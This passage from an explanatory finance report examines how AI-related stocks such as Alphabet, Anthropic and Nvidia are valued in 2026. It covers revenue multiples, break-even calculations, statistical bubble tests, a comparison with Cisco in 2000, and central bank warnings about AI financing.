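When every US firm counts equally, the difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for common return patterns. An investor would also have had to pay to trade every week. The best explanation is that AI advanced faster than investors expected during these two years, though a smaller part of the return may be a reward for risk. If so, the return should shrink once investors expect rapid progress, and could turn negative if AI progress falls short of their expectations.

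### Expected profit or the discount rate?

None of these studies shows exactly how much of the change in share prices came from higher expected profit and how much from a different discount rate. Analysts raised their forecasts after the releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which suggests that higher expected profit explains part of the change.

AI may also raise the discount rate. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk* that firms that invest more in AI become more sensitive to the whole market, as measured by beta. Investment in robots, other information technology or research had no similar effect. This is probably because AI gives firms new opportunities to grow, whose value rises and falls sharply with the economy.

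With a market premium of 3.70%, an increase in beta from 1.0 to 1.1 raises a firm's discount rate by 0.37 percentage points. If the discount rate started 4 points above expected growth, the share price falls 8.5% unless investors also expect faster growth. So when a firm's beta and share price both rise on AI news, investors may have raised their profit forecasts by more than the price change suggests.

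*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests whether investors earn a premium for exposure to news about the dangers of AI. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk and tested four types. News about privacy, misuse, or social and environmental harm had no reliable link with returns. Only a factor labelled "misinformation" had one. Firms whose shares rose most with this factor earned about 0.5% a month more than firms whose shares rose least or fell with it.

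The label is misleading, because the factor's peaks mostly came from news about AI laws and policy. Shen argues that such news reduces uncertainty, and that investors want a higher return from firms that suffer when policy is unclear. This premium is about a fifth of the one Borri and colleagues found, which makes it more plausible as a reward for risk. It also appeared before ChatGPT's release, so the recent boom did not create it.

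### What the studies mean for Alphabet

Alphabet belongs in several of these groups. It employs many programmers, whose tasks are among the most exposed, so AI could lower its costs. It also sells AI through Google Cloud, while rival assistants threaten its search business. An average for hundreds of firms, most of which only use AI, is a poor estimate of the combined effect on Alphabet.

Cheaper models like DeepSeek's should reduce the cost of providing AI answers in Search, but they also lower the prices Google can charge for Gemini and help its competitors. On January 27, 2025, when markets reacted to DeepSeek's release, Alphabet's shares fell about 4% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, so investors seem to have given more weight to the threat than to the savings that day.

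A single AI beta can hide effects like these. The earlier sum-of-the-parts valuation put Alphabet's advertising at $177 a share and Google Cloud at $88. If news about AI raised Cloud's value by 10% and lowered advertising's by 5%, Cloud would gain about $9 a share and advertising would lose about the same. Alphabet would appear to have no exposure to AI, even though the news had changed the value of both businesses. Even with a beta near zero, shareholders could lose money if Cloud's growth slowed while users kept leaving Search.

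## How are AI companies valued when they have little or no profit?

Investors usually value an AI company with little or no profit at a multiple of its revenue. They can then check that value by working out how much revenue the company would eventually need to justify it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, although it had made an operating loss in its latest quarter.

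If Alphabet's current profit stayed constant forever, it would account for 42% of the company's October share price. The same calculation gives Anthropic a value of zero. Even Anthropic's adjusted profit, which excludes the cost of stock-based pay and some charitable donations, would be worth only about $113 billion before tax, or less than 8% of Anthropic's price.

### Pricing by run-rate revenue

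A company that took in $500 million last month has a run rate of $6 billion, which is that month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Investors prefer this figure for fast-growing companies because the past year's revenue quickly goes out of date. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

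| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $1.5 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Four quarters to September 2026 | about $35bn | 42.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68bn | 22.1 |
| Run rate at the end of October | $81bn | 18.5 |

Valuing a company at a multiple of its revenue involves an unstated assumption about profit. If Anthropic eventually keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue after tax, a valuation of 18.5 times revenue is 62 times profit. If it keeps 15 cents, the same valuation is 123 times profit.

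Investors often choose the multiple by looking at similar companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026), a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, reported that OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion in August. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would be priced at about $740 billion. That may be close to what investors would pay, but if they are overpaying for Anthropic, it is too high as an estimate of what OpenAI is worth. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) expected investors to treat both companies this way, so that their shares would be "priced, rather than valued".

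### How a run rate can mislead

Two companies with the same run rate can have very different years ahead of them.

| | Growing 10% a month | Growing 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate today | $12bn | $12bn |
| Price at 20 times the run rate | $240bn | $240bn |
| Revenue over the next 12 months | $23.5bn | $13.7bn |
| Price divided by that revenue | 10 | 18 |

An investor who keeps using the same multiple after growth slows is therefore paying much more for each dollar of future revenue.

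A single month can also be unusual. You and Bye cite a report that Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion by the end of July. If that was July's revenue times twelve, the third-quarter total implies an average run rate of only about $69 billion in August and September. In that case, October's $81 billion was a sudden jump. In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, Ehsan (2026) calls it a one-month surge and cites a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply.

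Run-rate revenue gives less protection than Google Cloud's backlog because it is not contracted. Damodaran notes that companies might cut their spending on AI agents in a recession, and that Anthropic's five largest customers provide 25% of its revenue. At October's run rate, they would pay an average of about $4 billion each a year. Losing one of them would reduce Anthropic's value by $75 billion at a multiple of 18.5. If investors also lowered the multiple to 16, the total loss would be about $270 billion.

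*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates how much one year's growth matters to someone buying Anthropic at a reported price of $2 trillion. It assumes that, after next year, revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years from a starting point of $60 billion.

| Next year's revenue | Buyer's yearly return over ten years |
|---|---|
| About $82bn | 2.2% to 4.5% |
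| About $193bn | 11.4% to 13.9% |

The lower return is less than a US government bond pays. But $82 billion looks too pessimistic given October's run rate, published after this estimate, because Anthropic would reach $82 billion with almost no further growth.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

On October 26, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that companies must publish before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results a week later. Most of the figures in the table come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the others are calculated from the yearly and half-yearly totals.

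| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | about 130% | −$1.7bn |
| Second | $11.6bn | 144% | $1.0bn |
| Third | $17.0bn | 47% | −$0.6bn |

Anthropic's revenue was only $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, five times its revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash charge from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the lenders' right to receive them, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Anthropic paid out no cash, but the new shares reduce other owners' stakes.

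Damodaran puts the first-half operating loss at over $8 billion, which is roughly the net loss excluding that charge. The operating loss in the filing was $693 million, so most of the $8 billion came from items outside normal operations.

The cost of computing power fell from more than 250% of revenue to 48% over the quarters Damodaran examined. This decline may not continue. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

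Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes a more favourable view and calls Anthropic profitable, citing its cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic's cash flow looks better than Alphabet's partly because other companies buy most of the data centres and chips that Anthropic uses. Damodaran notes that Anthropic's accounts show little capital expenditure so far, but that it has promised to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power.

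By November those commitments had reached $900.9 billion, EconoTimes reports, including $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030. The $451.6 billion averages about $106 billion a year, more than Anthropic's run-rate revenue. To keep computing costs at 48% of revenue, the company would need to average about $220 billion a year in revenue over that period. Long-term contracts lower the cost of each unit of computing power, but they leave the company with large bills if customers buy less than it expects.

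### The revenue needed to break even

The break-even method starts from a company's price and works out how much revenue the company will need when it is mature to justify that price. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran applied it to Anthropic in August, when the rumoured price was $2 trillion. His figures imply a value of about 14.5 times after-tax operating profit at the end of the period.

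1. Investors require 10% a year, so the company must be worth $2 trillion × 1.1¹⁰, or $5.2 trillion, in ten years.
2. At 14.5 times profit, it must then earn about $358 billion a year after tax.
3. If it keeps 30% of revenue as after-tax profit, it needs about **$1.2 trillion** of yearly revenue.

A multiple of 14.5 is reasonable for a mature, profitable company. The constant-growth formula gives about the same multiple with a 10% discount rate, 4% growth and a 30% return on new investment. The method leaves out any cash paid to shareholders during the ten years, which is a small omission for a company that needs its cash to grow.

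Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Revenue needed | Yearly growth from $81bn |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.19tn | 31% |
| Price of $1.5tn | $0.89tn | 27% |
| Required return of 12% | $1.43tn | 33% |
| After-tax margin of 20% | $1.79tn | 36% |
| Final multiple of 20 | $0.86tn | 27% |
| 2% more shares each year | $1.45tn | 33% |
| 15 years to mature | $1.92tn | 23% |

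The margin matters most over ten years. A 30% margin would give Anthropic a higher margin than Alphabet, one of the world's most profitable large companies, which keeps about 26% of its revenue after tax. Damodaran expects high margins only for firms that sell premium AI, such as agents that replace expensive labour, and warns that their costs may also be harder to reduce. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and may not always choose the most profitable course.

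If investors have to wait longer, the company needs more revenue to justify its valuation, because they require a return for every extra year. It can grow more slowly each year but has to end up much larger.

### Damodaran's valuation and the public sale

Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion two days after it filed the prospectus. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that he forecasts revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036, with an operating margin between 27% and 28%. His best case for that year's revenue is $1.5 trillion and his worst is $200 billion.

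The break-even method shows how wide that range is. With a 30% after-tax margin and the same multiple, $1.5 trillion of revenue would justify a price of about $2.5 trillion today, but $200 billion would justify only about $335 billion. An investor who relies on a single estimate near the market price can therefore miss a large risk of loss.

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, doubts that such estimates mean much. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he suggests that the gap between valuations of $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion probably comes from assuming perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. That exaggerates the effect, because at a 10% discount rate the constant-growth formula gives a difference of about 8%, not 50%. His broader objection is stronger, since nobody can reliably forecast cash flows decades ahead for a product that barely existed a few years ago. A break-even calculation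 avoids some of this difficulty because it only shows what a buyer has to believe to break even.

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on November 18, above its planned range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and all but about $2 billion of that went to the company before fees. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts the company's valuation at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May.

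Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 17% above the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Yet *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a valuation below the $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The two figures apparently use different share counts. The $1.5 trillion is "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive. On that basis, the first-day close valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion.

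### The big market delusion

Each AI company's price can look reasonable on its own even when the prices cannot all be justified. Damodaran and the economist Bradford Cornell call this the "big market delusion". The founders and investors behind each company see a large new market and assume that their company will win a large part of it.

Suppose four AI companies are each valued at $1.5 trillion. With a 30% margin, each would need about $0.9 trillion of revenue in ten years to justify that value. If customers are spending $2 trillion by then, any one of the four could succeed by winning 45% of the market, but all four could not, because together they would need $3.6 trillion.

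If the four shared the market equally, each would be worth about $840 billion today, and someone who bought all of them for $6 trillion would have overpaid by about $2.6 trillion. The result is the same if one company takes the whole market and nobody knows which it will be. The winner would be worth about $3.4 trillion today, so each company, with a one-in-four chance of winning, would be worth about $840 billion. Competition would probably reduce these values by lowering margins.

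In the interview that excessreturnspod published in June, Damodaran said that SpaceX's prospectus put the AI market at $26 trillion, the largest market he had seen claimed in a prospectus. SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all competing for it.

Damodaran puts current revenue from all AI products and services at $250 billion a year, and Anthropic's October run rate is almost a third of that. To justify its offer price, Anthropic alone would need more than three times the $250 billion. Damodaran estimates that all AI product firms together need $5 trillion of yearly revenue within ten years, or more than $8 trillion if the market takes 15 years to mature.

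### Could the market grow enough?

The main reply is that AI revenue is growing unusually fast. You and Bye calculate that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Both companies are growing much faster than the 35% a year the whole market needs, but they would have to keep growing quickly long after becoming some of the world's largest businesses.

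Falling prices could also enlarge the market. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 10 to 13 each year. If a price falls by 90%, revenue doubles if customers use 20 times as much, but halves if they use only five times as much.

So far, Anthropic's customers have increased their use faster than prices have fallen. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much.

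A larger market may not bring larger profits to the companies that create it. If rivals offer similar models, these companies may have to cut prices as their costs fall. Nicolas accepts that any one model soon becomes cheap, but argues that a company can keep earning money by staying ahead with newer ones. That is plausible, but staying ahead requires continual spending on research and computing power, and investors have to subtract that spending from the profit. A lead can also shrink quickly, as when Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and OpenAI gained market share.

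### Nvidia, the opposite case

Nvidia already makes large profits from selling chips. Its latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion is equivalent to $463 billion a year, nearly twice what customers spend on all AI products and services. Unlike investors in Anthropic, who have to estimate when large profits will arrive, Nvidia's investors have to estimate how long its current profits will last.

Suppose a chip maker earns $100 billion a year after tax.

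| What happens to its profit | Value at a 9% discount rate | P/E |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same for ever | $1,111bn | 11.1 |
| Halves after five years | $750bn | 7.5 |
| Halves after two years | $644bn | 6.4 |

A low P/E is therefore not enough to make a supplier's shares cheap. Investors may simply expect its profit to fall.

A change of chief executive can also affect Nvidia's value. In November its board asked Jensen Huang to step down, and he agreed. *The Cost of Human Frailty* (Damodaran, 2026) examines what his departure might cost the company, and argues that a chief executive's role as a storyteller matters most when a company is very young or in decline. Nvidia's current sales depend more directly on spending by companies that build data centres.

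That spending could fall even while AI use keeps growing. If builders have 100 units of computing capacity, they buy 40 new units to expand by 40% in a year, but only 20 to expand by 20%. Apart from replacements for old chips, suppliers' sales would halve even though AI companies' computing power would still be growing.

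## Are AI share prices a bubble?

People call a share price a bubble if it is higher than the company's future cash can justify, if it rises explosively, or if it later crashes. Some AI shares have risen explosively, and Nvidia's price nearly halved in the autumn of 2026. It is much harder to establish whether AI shares are overpriced, because that depends on profits the companies have not yet earned.

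### Three meanings of "bubble"

| Example | Overpriced? | Explosive growth? | Later crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share always trades 30% above its value, and both grow 5% a year | Yes | No | No |
| A company's expected profit triples in a year, and its share price follows | No | Yes | No |
| A fairly priced company loses half its market to a new law | No | No | Yes |

Many internet shares fitted all three descriptions in 2000, which may be why people tend to treat them as one.

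Economists usually use "bubble" to mean overpricing. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) splits a share's price into its fundamental value (what its future cash is worth today) and a bubble component. In one standard theory, buyers pay for the bubble component only because they expect to sell it for more, so it has to grow at the return they require. If they require 9% a year, a bubble component of $20 must reach $21.80 after a year. If they also see a one-in-five chance that it will vanish during the year, it must reach $27.25 if it survives, a rise of about 36%.

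This is why researchers look for explosive price growth when they suspect a bubble, but such growth does not reliably end in a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) found 40 cases in which the shares of a US industry had gained at least 100% in two years, both outright and relative to the market. In 21 of those cases, prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years.

### How to test for explosive growth

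Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, tested the daily share prices of twelve large technology and chip companies. Their method starts with an autoregression, an equation that predicts a price from its own past:

**Today's price = a + δ × yesterday's price + effect of recent price changes + error**

If δ is 1, the price is a random walk, which moves each day by an unpredictable amount from the previous day's price. If δ is above 1, the expected rise grows with the price. With δ at 1.002 and the other terms at zero, the expected daily rise is 20 cents when the price is $100 and 40 cents when it is $200.

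The researchers date a bubble in four steps:

1. They estimate δ from an early stretch of prices, add one day, estimate it again, and continue to the end of the data.
2. Each time, they multiply the number of days, n, by δ − 1. With 500 days and a δ of 1.002, the result is 1.0.
3. The bubble starts when this number rises above log(n)/10, using natural logarithms, and stays there for at least two months. For 500 days, the threshold is 0.62.
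4. The bubble ends when the number falls below log(n)/2 and stays there for a month. For 500 days, that threshold is 3.1.

The thresholds come from simulated prices. The number stays below the starting threshold in about nine in ten simulations without a bubble, and above the ending threshold in about nine in ten with one. The ending threshold is higher because the number normally climbs far above the starting threshold during a bubble.

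Changes in volatility complicate the test, since share prices can move little for months and then swing sharply. An older method by Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011) assumes that daily shocks keep the same typical size, so a run of large swings can be misclassified as explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells let the size of the shocks change over time and set their thresholds accordingly. Their theory requires only that average volatility approaches a stable level over a long sample. For 2022 to 2026, the older method detects a bubble in the share prices of 11 of the 12 companies, while Sarkar and Wells's method detects one in six.

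### Results for each company

| Company or index | Explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still continuing when the data ended |
| TSMC, which makes advanced chips | From September 2025, still continuing |
| Micron, which makes memory chips | From October 2025, still continuing |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024, or January to August 2024 elsewhere in the paper |
| Broadcom, Palantir | Shorter episodes |
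| Meta, ASML | Brief episodes, but no bubble in the test of the whole period |
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021, none since 2022 |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | None that lasted |
| Nasdaq index | April 1995 to September 2000, none from 2020 to 2026 |

One in ten ordinary prices would exceed the threshold, so about one false alarm is likely among twelve companies. Six signals are more than that, but they are not independent evidence because these shares tend to move together.

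The result for Alphabet is also less certain than the paper's phrase "ongoing bubble" suggests. Sarkar and Wells calculated a 95% confidence interval for each company's δ over 2022 to 2026, and only Micron's was entirely above 1. Alphabet's share price over the whole period is therefore consistent with a random walk.

A start date does not mean that the price is already too high. The test dates the start of the internet bubble to April 1995, when the Nasdaq stood at about 820. Its lowest point after the crash was 1,114, in October 2002, so someone who bought in April 1995 and held throughout was still ahead. Prices can also keep rising after an end date. Nvidia's explosive growth ended by September 2024, but its shares reached $147 that November.

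Alphabet's share price rose from about $245 at the start of October 2025 to a peak of $409, then fell 42% to $238 in November 2026. It recovered to about $295 by the end of that month.

### Why prices alone cannot reveal overpricing

Suppose a company's expected profit and share price both double over a year, rising by the same percentage each day. Its P/E never changes, and nobody overpays. Yet δ is about 1.00275, so after 250 trading days the test gives 0.69, which is above the starting threshold of 0.55 and would count as a bubble.

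An investor has to compare the price with profit to tell the two apart. Alphabet's shares rose 67%, from $245 to $409, while its operating profit grew 30% over the year to September 2026. By October 29 the shares were only 16% above their starting point, so profit had grown faster than the price. Investors may have been too optimistic at the peak, or their optimism may have been reasonable until later news changed the outlook.

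A company's fundamental value depends on its future profits and the discount rate, so current profit alone is not enough to measure it. When a price looks wrong, either investors or the analyst's model may be wrong, which the economist Eugene Fama called the joint-test problem. In the earlier reverse calculation, Alphabet's price of $285 is fair if revenue grows 10% a year for ten years. An analyst who expects 8% growth would value the shares at about $243 and consider them 17% too expensive. Morningstar estimates their value at $433, which would make them cheap at $285.

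### Can uncertainty justify a high price?

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) that uncertainty about a company's growth can rationally raise its share price. The constant-growth formula shows why. For example, a share might pay a $5 dividend next year and have a discount rate of 9%.

| Expected long-run growth | Value |
|---|---|
| 4% for certain | $100 |
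| 2% | $71 |
| 6% | $167 |
| Equal chance of 2% or 6% | $119 |

Average growth is 4% in both the first and last rows, but the share with uncertain growth is worth 19% more because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away. If investors then learn that growth will be 2%, the price falls by 40%, from $119 to $71, even though no investor made a mistake.

Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's valuation in March 2000. They found that amount plausible because it was also consistent with the large daily swings in share prices. Critics can reply that excited investors also make prices volatile, so the match does not rule out overpricing.

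*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) adds a second reason for prices to fall. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, so investors can spread the risk and require little extra return for it. If the technology succeeds and spreads through the economy, its risks affect everyone, and investors demand a higher return. The discount rate can then rise enough to lower prices even though the technology is working. Babina and colleagues' finding that firms become more sensitive to the whole market when they invest in AI fits this account.

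The pattern is also easier to see in hindsight. Investors in 1995 did not know that the internet would transform the economy, and historians write little about the technologies that failed. The investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model could not have profited by predicting the fall.

Behavioural economists reply that investors often expect recent growth to last longer than it does. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) compared several investor surveys and found that investors expected the highest returns after prices had risen, when later returns tended to be low. Bordalo and colleagues, in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), sorted US companies by analysts' forecasts of long-term profit growth. Shares in the tenth of companies with the highest forecasts returned about 3% on average in the following year, compared with 15% for the tenth with the lowest.

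That gap is hard to explain by uncertainty alone. If investors' forecasts were right on average, some exciting companies would disappoint and others would beat expectations, but the group as a whole should not do so badly.

At the October price, however, investors were not simply extrapolating Alphabet's recent growth. If revenue kept growing at 25% a year, it would rise from $510 billion to about $4.8 trillion in ten years, but the share price required only about $1.3 trillion. Extrapolation is a greater danger for investors in Anthropic, whose valuation depends on very fast growth continuing for a decade.

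### Cisco in 2000

Cisco sold the equipment that directed internet traffic, and in March 2000 it briefly became the world's most valuable company, at about $555 billion. Its profits were growing, which makes it a better comparison for today's AI companies than the many internet firms that soon went bankrupt.

| | Cisco, March 27, 2000 | Alphabet, October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $80 | $285 |
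| Yearly profit per share | $0.36 | $10.75 |
| P/E | 222 | 27 |
| Share of the price explained by current profit, held constant at a 9% discount rate | 5% | 42% |
| Yearly profit growth needed for a 9% return over ten years | 36% | 10% |

Cisco's profit is for the financial year ending in July 2000, and Alphabet's is the normalised figure from the earlier valuation. The last row assumes that each P/E ends at 25 and leaves out dividends. For Cisco, a 9% return required a share price of about $190 after ten years, and therefore a profit of $7.58 a share.

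Cisco earned $1.33 a share in 2010. Its profit per share had grown 14% a year, an excellent result for a large company, but the shares were trading at about $26 in March of that year. They had fallen as low as $8.60 in 2002, 89% below their 2000 peak, and did not close above that peak until December 2025. By then, profit per share had risen about sevenfold, but the P/E had fallen to about a seventh of its peak. Including dividends, a buyer at the 2000 peak earned roughly 1% a year for almost 26 years, less than inflation.

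Investors correctly expected the internet to grow enormously and Cisco to profit from it, but they may have been wrong to pay for growth that almost no company achieves.

The comparison with Cisco fails mainly because Alphabet's P/E is much lower. If Alphabet's P/E fell from 27 to 20 over ten years, the decline would reduce shareholders' returns by about 3% a year, which profit growth could easily offset. The fall in Cisco's P/E from 222 to about 20 reduced its shareholders' returns by more than 20% a year.

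Cisco also differed from Alphabet in being a supplier, like Nvidia today. Its revenue fell 15% in its 2002 financial year, when telephone and internet companies stopped building networks. Alphabet is one of the companies building AI infrastructure, but its advertising profits make it far stronger financially than the telecom companies that borrowed heavily and failed.

Alphabet looks worse than Cisco in one respect. Cisco needed little equipment of its own and generated plenty of cash, while Alphabet's free cash flow is negative. Alphabet also has yet to deduct much of the cost of its new equipment from its profit, so its P/E of 27 may make the shares look cheaper than they are.

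Anthropic's valuation is closer to Cisco's, which peaked at about 29 times yearly revenue. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth 42.5 times its revenue over the past four quarters, or 18.5 times its October run rate, but it is growing much faster than Cisco did.

### The market fall of November 2026

On November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, according to the Associated Press article *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The chip maker AMD lost 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and Nvidia 9.3%. The day before, the US market had made its largest gain in three months.

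Democrats had won the midterm elections two days before. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, links the fall to what those victories might mean for data-centre construction. The Associated Press also cites worries about borrowing costs and that share prices had risen too far. But the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell that day, from 4.90% to 4.84%, so a rise in yields did not cause the drop in share prices.

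The fall is consistent with a bubble but does not prove there was one. Fewer data centres would mean fewer chip sales, which is a good reason to pay less for AMD shares. Investors also did not have to change their minds much, because a small revision to expected long-run growth or the discount rate can move prices this far.

Prices kept swinging afterwards. The S&P 500 briefly fell more than 11% below its October record, then recovered to within 5.3% of it by December 1, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Nvidia's share price recovered from nearly half its record to about two-thirds of it, helped by the return of Jensen Huang as chief executive. Because a scandal over exports to China also affected Nvidia at the time, its fall is a poor measure of investors' views on AI as a whole.

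Doubts about AI profits showed more clearly on December 4. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was falling behind its internal fourth-quarter revenue targets. With an hour of trading left, Nvidia was down 8.1% and CoreWeave 12%, while most stocks in the S&P 500 were up.

### Warnings from central banks

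The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. It warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reports the Bank's view that share prices were still high on some measures after the falls, and depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits investors expected.

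Borrowing is the newest part of the warning. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Shareholders bear most of the loss when a company they funded fails, but if the company has borrowed heavily, lenders can lose money too, and may then cut lending to everyone else.

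The US Federal Reserve also considers share prices high, as 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*. But it found that the market's P/E based on forecast earnings had fallen over the past year, because forecasts rose faster than prices. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that valuations rest on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes real demand hard to measure.

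These warnings are better evidence of risk than of overpricing. Central banks have to prepare for bad outcomes, even unlikely ones, and they do not publish a fair value for each company. The timing of their warnings is not a useful guide for investors either. In December 2025 the Bank of England compared US share prices with those before the dot-com crash, according to BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The S&P 500 closed at 7,401 on December 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), about 8% higher than when the Bank gave its warning.

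### The case on each side

The main evidence against a bubble is that S&P 500 earnings grew faster than share prices in the first ten months of 2026. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of profit, whereas in the late 1990s they paid more and more. Alphabet is also growing much faster than it needs to in order to justify its share price, and the revenue of the leading AI developers has multiplied every year. Sharp falls in share prices are normal when investors are unsure how large a new industry will become.

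People who believe there is a bubble can accept all of this and still argue that the profits will not last. Suppliers earn them from builders, who increasingly spend borrowed money, so a supplier's P/E may look modest only because of profits that will disappear when construction slows. Investors are also accepting an unusually small premium for holding shares, and companies that sell AI products may need more revenue than the whole market can provide to justify their share prices.

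Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They are most concerned about privately owned AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They see more support for the valuations of the large public suppliers, which already earn high margins. Their paper mainly proposes a set of tests, so these conclusions are judgements based on existing evidence rather than new measurements.

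Sarkar and Wells found their clearest signals at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron, which are all established, profitable companies. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because one looks for weak profits behind a high price and the other looks for explosive price growth. Private companies can't be tested for explosive price growth because they have no daily share price.

The two sides differ most on whether customers' spending will grow fast enough to replace construction as the source of the industry's profits. If it does not, Nvidia's profit could fall, and Anthropic would miss the revenue needed to justify its price. Alphabet would lose cloud sales and part of the value of its private stakes, but would still have its advertising business.
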